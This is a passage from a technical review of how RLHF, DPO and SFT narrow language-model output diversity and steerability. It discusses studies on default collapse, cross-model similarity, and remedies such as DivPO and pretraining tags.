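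The comparison changes if the labels are wrong or if the user draws several samples. In the table, the middle column assumes that judges overrate A by 2, and the other columns assume accurate labels.

| Target | Chance of A | Chance of A, biased labels | Chance that ten samples include B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, β = 0.1 | 0.0002% | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| RLHF, β = 1 | 26% | 73% | 98% |
| Preference matching | 14% | 55% | 97% |

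With a sharp target, everyone who asks a question gets the same answer, so a wrong answer reaches all of them and sampling again doesn't help. Karouzos and colleagues saw this on TruthfulQA. Taking the most frequent of 16 answers made every model less accurate than taking a single answer, because the models' answers had concentrated on the misconception that each question was designed to test.

On ordinary mathematics, majority voting helps models whose answers vary. It added 24 points to the base model's score on GSM8K but only 0.4 to the final Think model's. On a set of algebra problems, where two models were each about 49% accurate, voting added 15 points for the one with twice the diversity among correct answers and 7 for the other. For a developer who only wants correct answers, variety helps when accuracy is equal but is a poor substitute for accuracy. The base model reached only about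 80% on GSM8K with 16 samples, while the Think model scored 93% with one.

In creative work, the same training can help each reader but harm readers as a group. A language model judge preferred the Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Someone who wants a single bedtime story is better off, but a teacher whose thirty pupils all give the model the same prompt will get many similar stories.

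The Think line lost 78% of its semantic diversity on PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics. Karouzos and colleagues point out that their measures can't show which perspectives disappeared. A model might still present every major view in a much narrower range of styles, or it might drop a minority's view entirely without losing stylistic range.

### Default collapse and lost steerability

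A narrow default does limited harm if users can override it. For example, a model that normally suggests meat dishes can still help a vegan who mentions their diet. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether users can still override a model's defaults after training. They distinguish default collapse, in which a model takes one side when the prompt doesn't specify a view, from loss of steerability, in which it stops following instructions to take the other side.

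Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable options, each expressing one end of a cultural-value scale, such as individualism or collectivism. For each of six scales, the researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each end. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4; DPO on GPT-4.1 mini; and RLHF on Llama-3.1. They kept all questions about work and family out of training to see whether the effects would spread to new topics.

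All three methods caused default collapse. With SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all test questions well before completing one pass through the training data. The preference carried over to work and family questions and to answers in the models' own words, although the training used only multiple-choice questions.

The models also became harder to steer. At the start, they followed instructions to take either side on most questions. This ability declined as training continued, and with DPO and RLHF it declined further when the KL penalty was weaker. When steering failed on a multiple-choice question, the model gave the trained side's answer whichever side the prompt requested. Steerability lasted longer in free writing, where some models could still argue for a view they no longer chose in multiple-choice questions.

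The target formulas explain the default collapse but not the loss of steerability. Every label favoured one side, so the target for the default prompt is one-sided. But adding an instruction to take the other side creates a different prompt, for which the losses set no target. The change must have spread through parameters that the two kinds of prompt share. Noisy sampling can't explain it in the RLHF runs, because each question had only two answers and the researchers could calculate the objective exactly.

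To find out why steering failed, Dierking and colleagues asked the models which of the two answers expressed a given view. Recognition declined about as fast as steerability, and few of the failures were outright refusals to follow the instruction. They then trained the final Llama models briefly on recognition questions alone. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained defaults. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so part of the improvement may be transfer between similar tasks. Even so, the result suggests that a developer can restore steerability without giving up the default.

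To change the default itself, Dierking and colleagues propose adding a second penalty to the RLHF objective. The developer chooses a share q(s) for each perspective s, and the penalty, of strength κ, grows as the model's shares depart from it. At the optimum, the share of each perspective is

p(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(β/(β+κ)) · q(s)^(κ/(β+κ)),

where p_RLHF is its share under the ordinary RLHF target. The relative probabilities of answers within a perspective don't change. Suppose A and B express one view and C another. At β = 0.1, the ordinary target gives the first view 0.15%. If the developer asks for an even split and sets κ = 1, its share rises to 36%, nearly all of it B. As β shrinks towards zero, the share approaches one third instead of vanishing.

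MARA and a separate entropy weight also make the target distribution less concentrated, but neither lets a developer directly set the balance between views. Setting it directly requires someone to decide what the balance should be and which prompts call for it.

The practical version uses a language model to judge which view each answer expresses. In two early tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the balance of views moved closer to the chosen shares on one scale, but training pushed the model to one end of the other scale. The method pools answers across prompts, so a model could satisfy it by always taking the same side on each question, as long as the sides balanced overall. Dierking and colleagues think balance across prompts is arguably the better goal, since few people ask the same question repeatedly.

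### Similarity across models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models often give similar answers, so consulting several may not help users avoid one model's narrow output. They sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended questions that people had asked a chatbot. They measured how similar two answers were by comparing numerical representations of their meaning, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

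Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. When all 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed part of the data and found a smaller effect than it had first seemed to show. Jiang and colleagues had used the similarity of answers to unrelated questions, 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference point, but any two relevant answers to the same question are more alike than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70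 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original data, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so some excess similarity remains.

The reanalysis confirms that the time metaphors were concentrated. The river metaphor appeared in 90% of the original answers that the reanalysis covered and in 80% of a new set from 15 more recent models. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Without human answers to the same prompts, nobody can tell whether the models are narrower than people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

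The RLHF target suggests that training on a shared reward with a weak penalty can erase the differences between starting models. Suppose one reference model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. One answer sampled from each will match 29% of the time. With the same reward and β = 0.1, both targets put almost all their probability on C, and answers sampled from them match 99.8% of the time. This doesn't show that rewards caused the similarity in real models. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and training on other models' output as possible causes, but did not test them.

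Across 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people rating each item, scores from reward models and language-model judges agreed less well with average human ratings when the answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. Some of this decline is a statistical effect, because correlations tend to fall when the items compared differ less. But if reward models do give different scores to answers that people like equally, a weak KL penalty will turn those arbitrary differences into strong preferences.

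### Changing the data instead of the loss

An obvious remedy is to train on varied human writing. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, using mathematics problems from a school curriculum and teachers' comments on essays. They ran SFT on the human texts, and DPO with the human text as the preferred response and a model's text as the rejected one. The table shows the average similarity between outputs that passed a basic quality check, so lower numbers mean more variety.

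| Source | Problems | Problems, SFT | Problems, DPO | Comments | Comments, SFT | Comments, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.35 | – | – | 0.25 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Both methods made the output more varied, but usually still less varied than human writing. Quality suffered in several cases. Only 76% of the problems that Llama wrote after DPO were solvable, and only about 75% of the essay comments after SFT were accurate or relevant. On essay comments, the DPO loss collapsed almost immediately because human and model texts differed so clearly in style.

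The table's scores overstate how varied Qwen's comments are after SFT. The scores are similar to the teachers', but the SFT models repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often and relied on stock questions such as "Why is this relevant?" In mathematics, training hardly changed the kinds of task the models set. Problems requiring students to compute or construct something still made up 96% of the output, and tasks such as analysing someone else's reasoning remained rare.

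*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps the DPO loss and changes how the developer chooses pairs. The method, DivPO, works as follows for each prompt:

1. Sample several answers from the model and score them with a reward.
2. Separate the answers that reach a chosen reward threshold from those that don't.
3. Take as the winner the high-scoring answer that differs most from the others.
4. Take as the loser a low-scoring answer that resembles the others.

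An unusual good answer is therefore preferred even when a more typical one scores higher. According to Tan and colleagues, the method's developers report more variety in creative writing and in descriptions of invented people. How much quality is lost depends on the threshold, because differences in quality above it don't affect training. The same is true of MARA.

In the running example, with a threshold between A and B, A would lose every pair to either B or C. C would win more often than B because it is rarer under the reference model. But no pair compares B with C, so the optimum of the DPO loss gives A zero probability and does not determine the relative probabilities of B and C. Any balance that DivPO achieves between them must come from how training proceeds. Fresh samples should help, since the selection then favours whichever good answer is currently rarer.

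Springer and colleagues start much earlier, during pretraining, by inserting short tags before each passage that describe its topic, setting, people and so on. The model learns to write tags first and then text that fits them. During SFT, it trains on the answers but not on the tags, so its choice of subject stays close to what it learned in pretraining while its writing adapts to the new data. Given a prompt, the model first generates tags and then an answer that follows them.

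The table shows the variety of stories as an average entropy over eight features, such as genre and location.

| Model size (parameters) | Base model | Ordinary SFT | With tags | Share of the lost variety restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The headline figure of 85% is the best of three. Tags barely changed accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The largest model averaged 62.3% with tags and 62.4% with ordinary SFT. The stories were also more varied than stories of the same judged quality from ordinary SFT at any sampling temperature the researchers tried.

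The main drawback is that the developer has to pretrain the model on tagged text. Adding tags only during SFT gave little benefit, so the method can't repair an existing model through SFT alone. Springer and colleagues tested it only with SFT. If a developer followed it with RLHF and rewarded whole answers, the reward would also affect which tags the model generates, and a weak KL penalty could let its output narrow to the few subjects that score best.
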